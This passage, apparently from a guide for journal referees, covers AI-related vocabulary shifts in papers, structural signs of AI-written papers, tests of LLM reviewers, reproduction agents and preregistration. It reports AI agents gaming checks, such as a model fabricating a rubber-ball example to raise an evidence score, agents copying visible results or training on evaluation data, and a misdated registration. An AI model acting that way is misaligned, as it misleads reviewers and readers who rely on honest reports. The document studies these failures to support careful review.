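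Other nonsense phrases come from old errors. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traced "vegetative electron microscopy" to two articles from the 1950s. The software that digitised them joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Decades later the phrase appeared in Iranian papers, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a Russian chemist flagged it on PubPeer in 2022.

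By April 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers. Snoswell and colleagues gave language models snippets of the original articles to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense term, but the older GPT-2 did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. An author may therefore have got the term from a model, a bad translation or another paper. In any of these cases, asking for a definition exposes the problem because the term has no established meaning.

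### What vocabulary can show

Excess vocabulary, by contrast, consists of ordinary words, such as "delve" and "underscore", that became much more common after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, report that Kobak and colleagues found such words in about 10% of biomedical abstracts by 2024. Kousha and Thelwall searched six databases for 12 word families. In one large collection of biomedical papers, the share that used a form of "underscore" rose from 3.6% in 2022 to about 20% in 2024. The words also began to appear together, and the correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" rose from 0.03 to 0.45.

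Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, looked beyond biomedicine and tracked 80 terms in the full texts of 1.25 million articles from all fields of science, all from the publisher MDPI. "Underscores" appeared in 0.8% of articles in 2021 and 22.8% in 2025. But a list of suspicious words goes out of date quickly. "Delve" peaked at 4.9% in 2024 and fell to 2.1% a year later, perhaps because authors had learned to avoid it or because newer models use it less.

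Even a current list is weak evidence about a single paper. If language models caused the whole increase in a word since 2021, the chance that a model was behind its appearance in a 2025 article is

(share of articles in 2025 − share in 2021) / share in 2025.

The estimated chance is about 97% for "underscores" but only 51% for "crucial", which rose from 29.8% to 60.6%. A referee who took "crucial" as proof would therefore be wrong about half the time. The true chances are probably lower, because language also changes for other reasons. Authors may pick up a word from the papers they read.

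Even if readers could prove that a model helped with a paper, they would learn little about the quality of the research. Kousha and Thelwall note that word counts can't distinguish text that a model wrote from text that it edited. A paper on a careful trial may contain some of the 80 terms because its author asked a model to correct the English, while an agent that picked the best of 100 regressions may describe it without using any of them.

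Counting these words against a paper is also unfair to people who write in a second language, who benefit most from editing help. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, examined 21.36 million abstracts and found that vocabulary had shifted more among scholars in countries where English is not the native language. A referee who marks papers down for using "underscores" will penalise those scholars more often, whatever the quality of their work.

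### Polished and promotional prose

Editing changes how readers respond. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, had GPT-3.5 improve passages from language-technology papers and asked 20 experts to rate the original and improved versions. The experts found the improved versions easier to understand and more exciting overall, although the research behind them was the same. It was a pilot study with an old model, and current models write better.

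Times Higher Education's *AI’s hyperbole ‘making journal abstracts harder to read’* (2025) reports that Chengzhi Zhang and colleagues analysed more than 820,000 abstracts and found that promotional words such as "exceptional" and "pivotal" also became more common in computer science after ChatGPT's release. Zhang thinks the benefits of using models for academic writing generally outweigh the drawbacks. A referee can delete each such adjective and restore it only if a number in the paper supports it.

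Good prose used to be a rough sign of good work. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested this on preprints posted from 2023 to June 2024. Preprints with more complex writing were more likely to be in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by the end of that period if they showed no signs of language-model use, but less likely if they did. The same reversal appeared for promotional language, and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

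The researchers conclude that complex prose from a model often disguises weak work. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if reviewers recognised the style and marked it down, as they may have done. The researchers ran their detector only on abstracts, and it will have missed authors who heavily edited the model's text. Whichever explanation is right, a referee can no longer infer much from fluent writing. Dense writing is still a fair complaint if it hides what the agent did, as it did for one reviewer in the shadow evaluations.

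### How the parts of a paper connect

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Science or Slop?*, examined how a paper's sections, claims, citations and figures relate to one another, rather than its wording. They collected 390 AI-generated papers: 143 from the automated system FARS and all 247 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a venue for papers written mainly by AI. They paired each with a human-written paper, usually of the same type and on the same problem. They then scored every paper on six measures and tested how often the AI paper in a pair scored worse, which would happen half the time by chance.

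| Measure | What counts against a paper | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-section references | Sections, tables or figures that no other section refers to | 90.5% |
| Figure exposition | Settings, results or commentary cluttering the diagram of the method | 80.9% |
| Citation isolation | Sentences that cite one work without relating it to another | 79.3% |
| Evidence gap | Tables of results but no concrete example anywhere | 76.4% |
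| Macro redundancy | Sentences that mostly repeat an earlier section | 72.3% |
| Argument graph | Key claims in the introduction that come before their main support | 58.6% |
| All six combined | | 85.9% |

The best text detector, Binoculars, ranked 68.7% of the pairs correctly. It uses two language models to measure how predictable the wording is. Two automated reviewers that read the full papers did no better.

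The advantage nearly disappears when someone judges papers one at a time. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human papers, the combined score catches 27% of the AI papers and Binoculars catches 24%. If agents wrote 200 of a journal's 1,000 submissions, the combined score would flag 54 of them along with 40 papers by people. Cross-section references alone would catch 65% of the AI papers, but that figure needs a second test on other papers.

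The comparison was uneven. Top venues had accepted every human paper, while Agents4Science had rejected 199 of its 247 submissions, so the measures may partly separate good papers from bad ones. The researchers had to reconstruct 229 of the AI papers from PDFs but read the human papers from source files. Any cross-reference lost in the conversion would count against the AI paper. The researchers also had to relax the matching rules for 62 pairs.

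The measures seem to track quality to some extent. For human-written submissions to a machine-learning conference, the average estimated probability that a paper was AI-generated fell from 26% to 12% as reviewers' ratings rose from 2 to 9. In each of nine years, rejected papers tended to look more AI-like than accepted ones.

"Scientific slop" is itself a coined term, which the researchers define as recurring failures in the connections that let readers follow a paper's reasoning. If we replace the term with what they counted, the finding is more modest: the AI papers had more tables that no other section mentioned, more repeated sentences and fewer examples. Those are real faults, but a paper can avoid all of them and still draw the wrong conclusion from its data.

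### Lower scores without better reasoning

Oh and colleagues then told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which faults each AI paper had and where, and asked it to fix them. On three of the six measures, the revised papers scored better than the average human paper. But in the examples the researchers examined, the reasoning had not improved. When the model removed a repeated sentence, it also deleted the four citations in it. To connect the sections, it added cross-references to three sections, three tables and two figures to a conclusion, most of which were not used to support a claim.

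The worst case was a paper with no concrete example. The model invented one about a rubber ball falling five metres, including a response it attributed to the tested system. Neither the paper nor the experiment's records contained anything like it. This fabricated evidence moved the evidence-gap score from the worst possible value to the best.

The researchers' own method adds a second model that checks every change against the original paper, the code and the results, and reverses any change they don't support. In the rubber-ball paper, this led to a plain statement that the paper showed no individual cases. Across the six measures, the method reduced the total distance from the human averages from 1.78 to 0.52, while the best ordinary revision reduced it to 1.40. Part of that gain comes from a scoring rule that counts an admitted lack of examples as only half a fault. The method also leaves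 the experiments and reported results unchanged, so it would make the prose around a selectively reported result clearer but leave the result in the paper.

A referee can still use the measures to guide their reading. If no other section mentions a table, the referee can ask which claim it supports. If the paper reports only averages, the referee can ask to see one case, and should then ask for the file it came from.

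## Using automated review tools and checking their findings

Software can do part of this checking, and journals have a strong reason to use it. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) reports that Elsevier received 3.5 million submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025. At journals that use one large submission system, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. The tools find many real errors, but they miss some and report others that don't exist, so a referee has to know how much to trust them.

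### What each tool takes in and gives out

An LLM reviewer is a large language model asked to find errors in a paper or to score it. The simplest version gets the PDF and a one-line request for a referee report. More elaborate ones, such as the public tool Skepthical, also run code to verify numbers and open the cited papers to check whether they support the text. Like LLM reviewers, Statcheck and RIGOURATE need only the paper, but each does a single task. Other tools need more.

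| Tool | What it takes in | What it gives out | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM reviewer | The paper | A list of suspected errors, often with a score | Analyses that the paper leaves out |
| Rerun agent | The data, with the authors' code or a description of the methods | New values to compare with the reported ones | Whether the authors chose the analysis for its result |
| Plan checker | The plan, the paper and preferably the run log | A list of departures from the plan | Faults in the plan itself |

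The last column shows why a reviewing model could pass opposing analyses of immigration about equally often. A plan checker could catch the search that produced them if an honest plan exists, but there is little evidence on how well these tools work. The closest example is Shi and colleagues' auditor, which compares an agent's record with the rules of its task. A referee can also give a general-purpose model the plan and the paper and ask it to list every difference.

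### Tools in use in 2026

In August 2026 the American Economic Association announced that its journals would use Refine, a commercial LLM reviewer. According to Rousseau's *Annual Elections and Other Announcements* (2026), editors will run it on papers that have received, or are close to receiving, an invitation to revise. They will use it only as a technical check, not to judge a paper's importance or to screen submissions in bulk. Authors see the output and decide which suggestions to follow. This is a sensible way to use an imperfect tool, because authors can answer a false alarm before it does harm.

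AAAI-26, a large AI conference, added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. ICLR (2026), a machine-learning conference, requires reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and holds them responsible for what they submit. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that ICML, another machine-learning conference, ran on its rules for using models. Scores under the different rules differed by only 0.002 points across 24,661 submissions, according to Voss's *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (2026). Either using models changed scores little or reviewers ignored the rules.

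King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct. They also cite two smaller comparisons with conflicting results. In one, human reviewers of 119 *BMJ Open* articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria. A review can be better than an expert's and still miss a serious error, so a referee also needs tests of the tools on papers with known errors.

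### How many known errors they find

Researchers usually test review tools by planting errors in real papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a changed second decimal to percentages that add up to more than 100. The team ran twelve AI reviewers, including its own Skepthical, on both the altered copies and the originals. It used a panel of models to determine which errors each review had found, and models together with calculations in code to check for false alarms.

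| Reviewer | Errors caught, astrophysics | Errors caught, machine learning | False flags on unaltered astrophysics papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% |

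The prompt matters a great deal, even for an agent with tools. Claude Code caught 28.8% of the astrophysics errors and wrote no checking scripts when given the one-sentence prompt, but it caught 61.0% and wrote 21 scripts when given detailed instructions. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. Skepthical, which has to open them, caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other reviewer caught more than 26.7%. Two small models trained to review papers caught less than 3% of all errors.

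In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) ran a similar test on empirical work, with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71 for about $0.30 per paper. Refine caught 57 for about $50 per paper, though it caught the most errors that no other system found. The eleven systems together caught 93.

All seven errors that went undetected were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures and exclusions, so p-hacking was possible. No system flagged the missing statements. His first set of planted errors had been too easy to catch, and he made the test harder partly by deleting text. An agent's paper that leaves out 99 of its 100 analyses also has an omission of this kind, so a referee should not expect an LLM reviewer to notice it.

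Errors in the reasoning can also be hard to find. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several reviewers on 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. The best reviewer caught 27% of the alterations. The reviewers often overlooked inconsistent numbers and reversed causes, and some identified an error in their working notes but left it out of the final review. Newer or larger systems may do better. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors, including p-hacking and misread results, in 74 papers from eight fields. According to Litvak, the best system caught 71.6% of them, though that figure also covers simpler errors such as a wrong sign in an equation.

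Planted errors may differ from the ones authors make. The benchmark SPOT, introduced in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), instead uses errors that led to a published correction or a retraction. No model in the original test found more than 21.1% of them. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reported that a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found over half of the 29 errors in a subset of SPOT. The subset contained only faulty equations and proofs in mathematics and computer science, so part of the improvement may come from the choice of errors.

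### What a flag is worth

Suppose a tool catches 60% of flawed papers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. The share of its flags that are right is

(0.6 × b) / (0.6 × b + 0.1 × (1 − b)),

where b is the base rate, the share of all papers that are flawed. If 20% of 1,000 papers are flawed, the tool flags 120 of the 200 flawed papers and 80 of the 800 sound ones, so 60% of its flags are right. If only 5% are flawed, it flags 30 flawed papers and 95 sound ones, and 24% of its flags are right.

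| Flawed papers in 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged papers that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 95 | 24% | 2% |
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% | 10% |
| 844 | 506 | 16 | 97% | 71% |

The last row uses the share of submissions that failed the strict integrity check in *Into the Unknown*. Among papers like those, nearly every flag would be correct, but most of the unflagged papers would be flawed too, so a clean report would be very weak evidence that a paper is sound. A referee who knows nothing about a paper's origin can't tell which row applies, so every flag needs checking and a clean report never replaces the other checks.

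The false-alarm rates in the previous table instead measure the share of individual flags that were clearly false. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and only about three were clearly false. But that is about seven flags per paper, so the presence of a flag can't separate flawed papers from sound ones. False-alarm rates also varied by type of flag. Zubeldia and colleagues found that 3% of flags about general issues were false, compared with 30% of flags about mathematics in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

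Checking a tool's flags takes time, even when they are correct. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, of which only about seven matched a planted error. Nobody checked whether the rest were right. At five minutes each, checking 51 comments would take more than four hours.

### Adding a second model

In Litvak's test, running the same model again did not help, but adding other models did. The best general-purpose model caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the general-purpose models together caught 91. But different models also tend to miss the same errors. All eleven systems missed 7 of the 100, whereas if they had missed errors independently, they would all have missed a given error about once in 6,500 times.

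*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) found the same problem with broader judgements. It compared up to eight models with the human reviewers of 1,404 conference submissions. One model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did, but eight models together were only as good as 2.4 to 3.0 people. The models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. None of the six remedies Mueller tried, including more varied models, both restored independent judgement and improved the scores.

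A second model from another company is therefore worth the small cost if the aim is to find more errors. If two models both rate a paper as sound, the referee should treat that as somewhat stronger evidence than one opinion but weaker evidence than two independent opinions.

### Scores and repeated runs

A score is the least useful thing to ask an automated reviewer for, because it often changes when the same model reviews the same paper again. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had several models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna did so for just over 30%.

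This sounds worse than it is, because ten identical scores is a strict standard. A model that gave its usual score in 94.5% of reviews would still give the same score all ten times for only 57% of papers (0.945^10). Depending on the model, 91.5% to 100% of papers had scores that stayed within one point. That is consistent enough to separate strong papers from weak ones if the scores are right, but not to decide about a paper near the cut-off.

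A steady score can also be wrong. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), Alharbi had two older open models review 165 ICLR submissions. Human reviewers had given the clear rejections an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clear acceptances 6.8. Without figures, both models gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. Newer models disagree with one another. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), Claude Haiku rated 7% of 150 papers as weak accept or higher and Claude Sonnet rated 17%, although Sonnet seldom changed its own rating when asked for a rating alone. Wording alone can also raise a model's score, a bias *Style over Substance?* (2026) investigates with 504 papers.

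Models grade more consistently on specific questions than on a paper overall. *Into the Unknown* had each of its two judge models grade the submissions four times. Claude Opus 5.5 was consistent on 92.7% of the individual integrity criteria and 94.9% of the scientists' own criteria, but it gave only 57.7% of the submissions the same overall grade all four times. This is expected when a single failed criterion can change the grade. If a grade depends on eight criteria and each independently stays the same 93% of the time, all eight stay the same only 56% of the time. GPT-6-Astra was less consistent on individual criteria but repeated its overall grade for 86.5% of the submissions, because its changes more often affected papers that failed anyway.

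### Agents that rerun the analysis

An agent that reruns a paper's analysis can confirm a number that an LLM reviewer can only compare with other numbers in the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 results from 54 social-science papers, giving them the original data and code. Claude Code reproduced 93.4% of the results and Codex 62.1%. Codex often failed because of missing software packages or file paths that worked only on the original authors' computers, so its failures didn't mean the results were wrong.

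Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the right answer was to say so. Each agent attempted each task three times, which gives 30 attempts:

| What the agent received | Claude Code correct | Codex correct |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| The paper as well | 19 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| The paper and a confirmatory prompt | 21 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

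The confirmatory prompt told the agent to try defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the published ones. Alizadeh and colleagues report that it made both agents miss non-reproducible results more often. For Claude Code, however, they compare the bottom row with the top one, and those rows also differ in whether the agent had the paper. Giving it the paper accounts for the whole drop, so the prompt seems to have hurt only Codex. Even that is uncertain with ten tasks, but giving an agent the published answer is clearly risky. The prompt also raised Codex's accuracy across all tasks from 62.1% to 74.1%, mostly because Codex gave up less often, so a user could easily think the prompt was an improvement.

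When an agent is used to reproduce a paper's results, the safest approach is to hide those results from it. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues gave agents the data, a description of the methods and empty tables to fill in. In early trials, agents that could see the results had often copied them. The three best agents got the sign of a coefficient right more than 85% of the time, and their estimates fell within the published 95% confidence interval more than 70% of the time. People had already reproduced all 48 papers, so the mismatches were not evidence that the published numbers were wrong. Most came from incomplete descriptions of methods in the papers, and some from the agents' own mistakes. A referee who finds a mismatch should therefore first ask the authors what the description left out.

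An agent may also agree with a paper too readily. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse 180 studies without the original code. The model produced a usable estimate for 169, reached the published conclusion in 80% of those, and came within 0.05 of the published Cohen's d in 24%. In 82 studies that people had also reanalysed, the model agreed with the original conclusion 95% of the time and the human analysts 83%. The model's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the human analysts'. It may have been more accurate than the people, or it may have followed the paper more closely. Giving it only the abstract made little difference to how often it matched the published effect, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation, because the abstract already states the main finding.

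Agents can catch errors in other agents' work, but some problems may remain unresolved. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used separate agents to audit each step of its reanalyses. In the first round, an auditor found errors that needed fixing in the analyses for 49 papers. After the last round, 108 serious findings were still unresolved, including 14 that could change an estimate. The benchmarks used to test review tools can also contain mistakes. *PaperRepro* (2026), which presents a system for judging whether social-science papers reproduce, had to correct the benchmark used to test that system.

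### When authors run the tools first

Authors can buy the same tools as journals, and an agent can run one on its own draft at almost no cost. Suppose 200 of 1,000 papers are flawed, and the authors use the journal's tool, which catches 60% of flawed papers. If they fix every real problem it finds, 80 flawed papers remain. The tool has already missed these, so when the journal runs it again, almost every flag will be a false alarm. If the journal instead used a different tool that caught 60% of the 80 flawed papers and flagged 10% of the 920 sound ones, 48 flags would be correct and 92 would be false, so only 34% would be correct. In practice the second tool would catch fewer flawed papers, because different models miss some of the same flaws.

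Science still benefits if authors correct a real error in 120 papers. But authors may fix only what the tool detects and leave the underlying problem, as happened when a model invented the rubber-ball example to fill a gap. Fourie (2026), in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, shows how this makes a journal's approval less informative. In his example, a screening tool passes 75% of good papers and 20% of bad ones. If 400 of 1,000 papers are good, it passes 300 good and 120 bad, so 71% of the approved papers are good. If authors can easily fix everything the tool checks without improving the research, all 1,000 pass and only 40% of the approved papers are good.

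This is a theoretical model, and nobody has measured how many authors behave this way. It assumes that expert reviewers can't be fooled like this, which is optimistic given how many opposed analyses passed human review in the persona experiment. But the main point holds for any tool that authors can run. A referee should give little weight to an author's claim that an AI review found no problems, and spend the time saved on what the tool can't check, such as unreported analyses and the raw files.

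### Working through the flags

The referee should ask the tool to quote the passage containing each suspected error, say what is wrong with it, and show the calculation or the conflicting passage, so that someone can check it. Alharbi found that adding one sentence asking the models to cross-check numbers, tables and figures raised the share of planted errors they caught from 12.1% to 22.2%. The referee should also ask for the complete list of suspected errors, because a polished review may leave out some that the model found. The referee should ask separately about omissions from the paper, such as outcomes the authors measured but did not report.

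A person has to verify every flag before it goes into a report. If the tool reports that t(38) = 1.85 gives p = 0.072 instead of the reported 0.03, the referee can recompute it in a minute. If it flags a figure as contradicting the text, the referee should look at the figure. Half of the reviews that Alharbi's models wrote from text alone described figures the models had never received. A comment such as "the sample may be too small" isn't a finding until someone has calculated the power. The referee should start with the flags that would change the headline result, and can send any they can't settle to the authors as questions.

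A manuscript under review is confidential, so the referee has to check the journal's rules before uploading it. The American Economic Review requires reviewers to disclose in their cover letter any use of AI and to use only tools guaranteed not to train models on the manuscript. Removing the authors' names may not keep them anonymous. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that recent models can identify some papers' authors from the title, which matters when authors resubmit a paper elsewhere. The study also argues against treating a model's scores as stable measurements, so the referee should note the model's version and the prompt.

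The referee should write down their own concerns before opening the tool's report. Fourie describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which an AI report makes each referee more accurate, but the editor can still learn less because sharing the report leads all the referees to make the same errors. The editor can avoid this by withholding the AI report until the referees have sent their own.

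## What to require before the analysis starts

Some faults leave no evidence for a referee to check. If a user ran an agent ten times and deleted nine of the logs, no review tool can recover them. A plan that an agent wrote after seeing the results will match the paper, so comparing the two won't expose the problem. Editors, funders and supervisors can prevent some of these faults by setting conditions before anyone analyses the data.

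### Preregistration and Registered Reports

Preregistration means filing the hypotheses, methods and analysis plan in a public registry before collecting the data. *Practical routes to preregistration* describes Registered Reports, which add a two-stage review by a journal. Referees first judge the question and methods, before any data exist. If the editor then accepts the paper in principle, the journal must publish the finished version whatever the results, provided the authors followed the plan. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

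*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. The 96% can't be a full record of what psychologists tested, because even if every hypothesis were true and every study had 80% power, only about 80% would be supported. But the format may not explain the whole gap, since authors may choose it for riskier hypotheses. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* has the same weakness, because studies weren't randomly assigned to the format.

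The evidence for ordinary preregistration is weaker. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues) matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. It found no clear difference in effect sizes or in how often results were significant, though the second comparison was imprecise. The preregistered studies had larger samples, averaging 960 against 537.

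Vague plans may be part of the reason preregistration doesn't always reduce p-hacking. *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics and found no sign that registration alone reduced p-hacking. It did find signs of less p-hacking and publication bias when researchers had also filed a detailed analysis plan.

### Comparing the plan with the paper

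A reviewer can compare the paper with its plan item by item. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes how Peter Clayson's team did this for brain-recording studies, using eight items: the research question, the direction of the hypothesis, the variables, their measurement, the sample size, the data collection, the exclusions and the statistical method. Only 15 of 92 published papers matched their plans on every item. Clayson thinks most authors were short of time, not dishonest.

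Suppose the job-training paper had a plan:

| Item | Plan | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Training raises employment | Same |
| Main outcome | In work after 12 months | In work after 6 months |
| Exclusions | None | People under 25 |
| Controls | None | Age, sex and education |

The paper mentions none of the three changes. If the authors could have kept or changed each item, they had 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 specifications to choose from, and the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 34%. The reviewer should ask for the result of the planned analysis. If that result is 0.4 percentage points with p = 0.60, the reported 2.1 points is an exploratory finding.

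Undisclosed changes are often omissions. *A manifesto for reproducible science* cites a study of psychology experiments in which 40% of the published reports left out an experimental condition and about 70% left out an outcome. The omitted outcomes were more likely to be negative. A reviewer who reads only the paper won't notice these omissions.

A change is acceptable if the authors disclose it and say when they made it. For example, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of language models that invent software package names, logs 20 dated changes: 13 from before the first live check, six from after it but before the researchers saw any group-level result, and one from after the analysis. Readers can therefore see which changes could have depended on the results.

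### Plans written minutes before the results

A timestamp shows when someone filed a plan, but not what they had already seen. This matters little for a trial that hasn't recruited anyone yet, but with an existing dataset, an agent can try many specifications before filing a plan. The agents in the persona experiment fitted 100 specifications in about 15 minutes, so an agent could run a search like that, write a plan around the best result, file it and rerun the analysis within an hour. The paper would then match a plan dated before the rerun.

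Some recent studies of AI agents left little or no time between plan and results. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) fixed the final form of its main analysis five minutes before saving the first results. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), two of the three models had begun reviewing code a day before the researchers filed the registration, although no complete record existed yet. For *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), Dong had a Claude agent design, run and write up a series of studies. One analysis was registered a day after the agent had computed its result, in a document that wrongly stated that the registration came first. Dong withdrew the document and reported the error. All three papers disclose their timing, but less careful authors may not.

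The reviewer should ask when the agent first had access to the data. A download record from whoever holds the data is better evidence than the date on the plan, especially if the plan was kept in the authors' repository, where they can set the dates. Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews such plans, grades how well a study is protected against bias from seeing the data before the plan is settled. At Level 6, none of the data exists until the plan has been accepted in principle.

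### What to fix when agents are involved

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template for studies in which language models take the place of human participants. Most of it also suits a study that a research agent carries out. A complete plan would contain entries like these:

| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings and dates of access |
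| Prompt | The full text, including system instructions |
| Tools | Software, web access, and limits on time and tokens |
| Number of runs | 20 for each condition, all reported |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 20 runs, whatever the results |
| Failed runs | Repeat a crashed run once, then count it as missing |
| Outcome and test | One main outcome, one test and a threshold |
| Pilot history | 15 prompts and three models tried |

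The pilot history matters because people usually refine prompts by looking at the output. If a researcher tried 15 prompts on the research question itself and registered the one that gave p < 0.05, the chance of a false positive was up to 54% before the study began. Running the registered prompt on material not used in the pilot would bring that chance back to 5%.

The plan can still allow for surprises by setting rules for them in advance. Vaccaro gives the example of adding 500 tokens of context if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%. A stopping rule can also depend on the data collected so far, as long as it doesn't depend on the result of interest. Dong needed faulty programs to test an AI auditor, and planned to generate programs until at least 100 were faulty or three rounds were complete. The count reached 110 after two rounds, before any auditor had read a program.

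To show how much design and analysis choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models' estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. Combining nine models with different prompts, questions and exclusion rules gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some versions showed a stronger effect than is typical in people, some showed no effect, and some showed the reverse.

Vaccaro rightly argues that preregistration still matters when anyone can repeat an experiment for a dollar, because cheap experiments make a hidden search easier. But the template can't prevent such a search, since it relies on authors to report their pilots honestly and to confirm that they have not yet collected data.

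### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes a method that removes some of that reliance on honesty. It is for studies that use a language model to label data, such as sorting peer reviews into human-written and AI-written.

The researcher first chooses the prompt and settings using current models, then registers the whole analysis along with a rule for which future models count, such as general-purpose models from four named companies below a certain price. The rule must be exact enough for an outsider to apply. The researcher then runs the analysis on the first eligible model to come out, so nobody can have tuned the prompt to that model, because it did not exist when the prompt was registered. In the period studied, the median wait would have been about ten days.

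The test used two tasks with known answers. One was to find AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, when there should have been none. The other was to compare 100 pairs of food diaries and identify whether the second day had fewer calories, which was true for about half the pairs. Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

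On the next model, the hack failed in 17 of 23 cases with the reviews and 32 of 44 with the diaries. The researchers also followed their own method and registered the study on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

The diary result is less impressive than it looks, because a model that guessed on all 100 pairs would reach the 53% threshold about 31% of the time. Across the published results, 24% of all usable runs reached the threshold, as did 27% of the repeats of successful hacks, so most of those "hacks" may have been luck. With the reviews, 12% of all runs reached the threshold but 26% of the repeats did, so some prompts probably did carry a bias from one model to the next. The method protects well against lucky results but less well against a prompt that biases every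 model in the same direction.

It also helps only if the language model produces the data, because a regression on an existing survey gives the same result whichever model writes the code.

### Held-out data, opened once

The simplest protection for existing data is to hide part of it. Someone other than the agent's user sets aside a random half. The agent explores the other half freely, chooses one analysis and saves it as a program. The person holding the hidden half then runs the program on it once, and the paper reports that result.

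The resulting p-value needs no correction, because the hidden half wasn't used to choose the analysis. Trying a second analysis on the same half would remove this protection. The hidden half should also be stored where the agent can't access it, since some of the flight-delay agents trained on evaluation data they could access.

Gunsilius and colleagues point out that splitting the data restricts the agent. It also reduces statistical power. In the jobseeker trial, a test on half the people would have about 50% power to detect the 6.2-point effect and 86% for the 9.6-point effect. The replay correction leaves similar power, but the split needs no replays. The split's actual power would be somewhat lower, because the agent might choose an outcome that the programme did not affect.

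Splitting the data works badly for small datasets, such as a comparison of 20 countries. It may also fail for well-known ones, because the model's training data could have included the published results.

### Asking an agent to break the claim

Fa and Culjak, whose two agents reached opposite conclusions about vitamin D, propose that authors have an agent look for ways their claim could be wrong. The agent would suggest other explanations for the result and run the checks most likely to expose them. Authors used to have the excuse that such checks took too long, but an agent can run them almost as quickly as the original analysis. Journals could require data and working code, and encourage reviewers to use an agent to try to refute the main claim.

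An existing system called POPPER does part of this. It tests a series of predictions that should hold if a hypothesis is true, and combines the p-values by turning them into e-values. If there is no effect, an e-value averages at most 1, so it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. One standard conversion is

e = 1 / (2 × √p).

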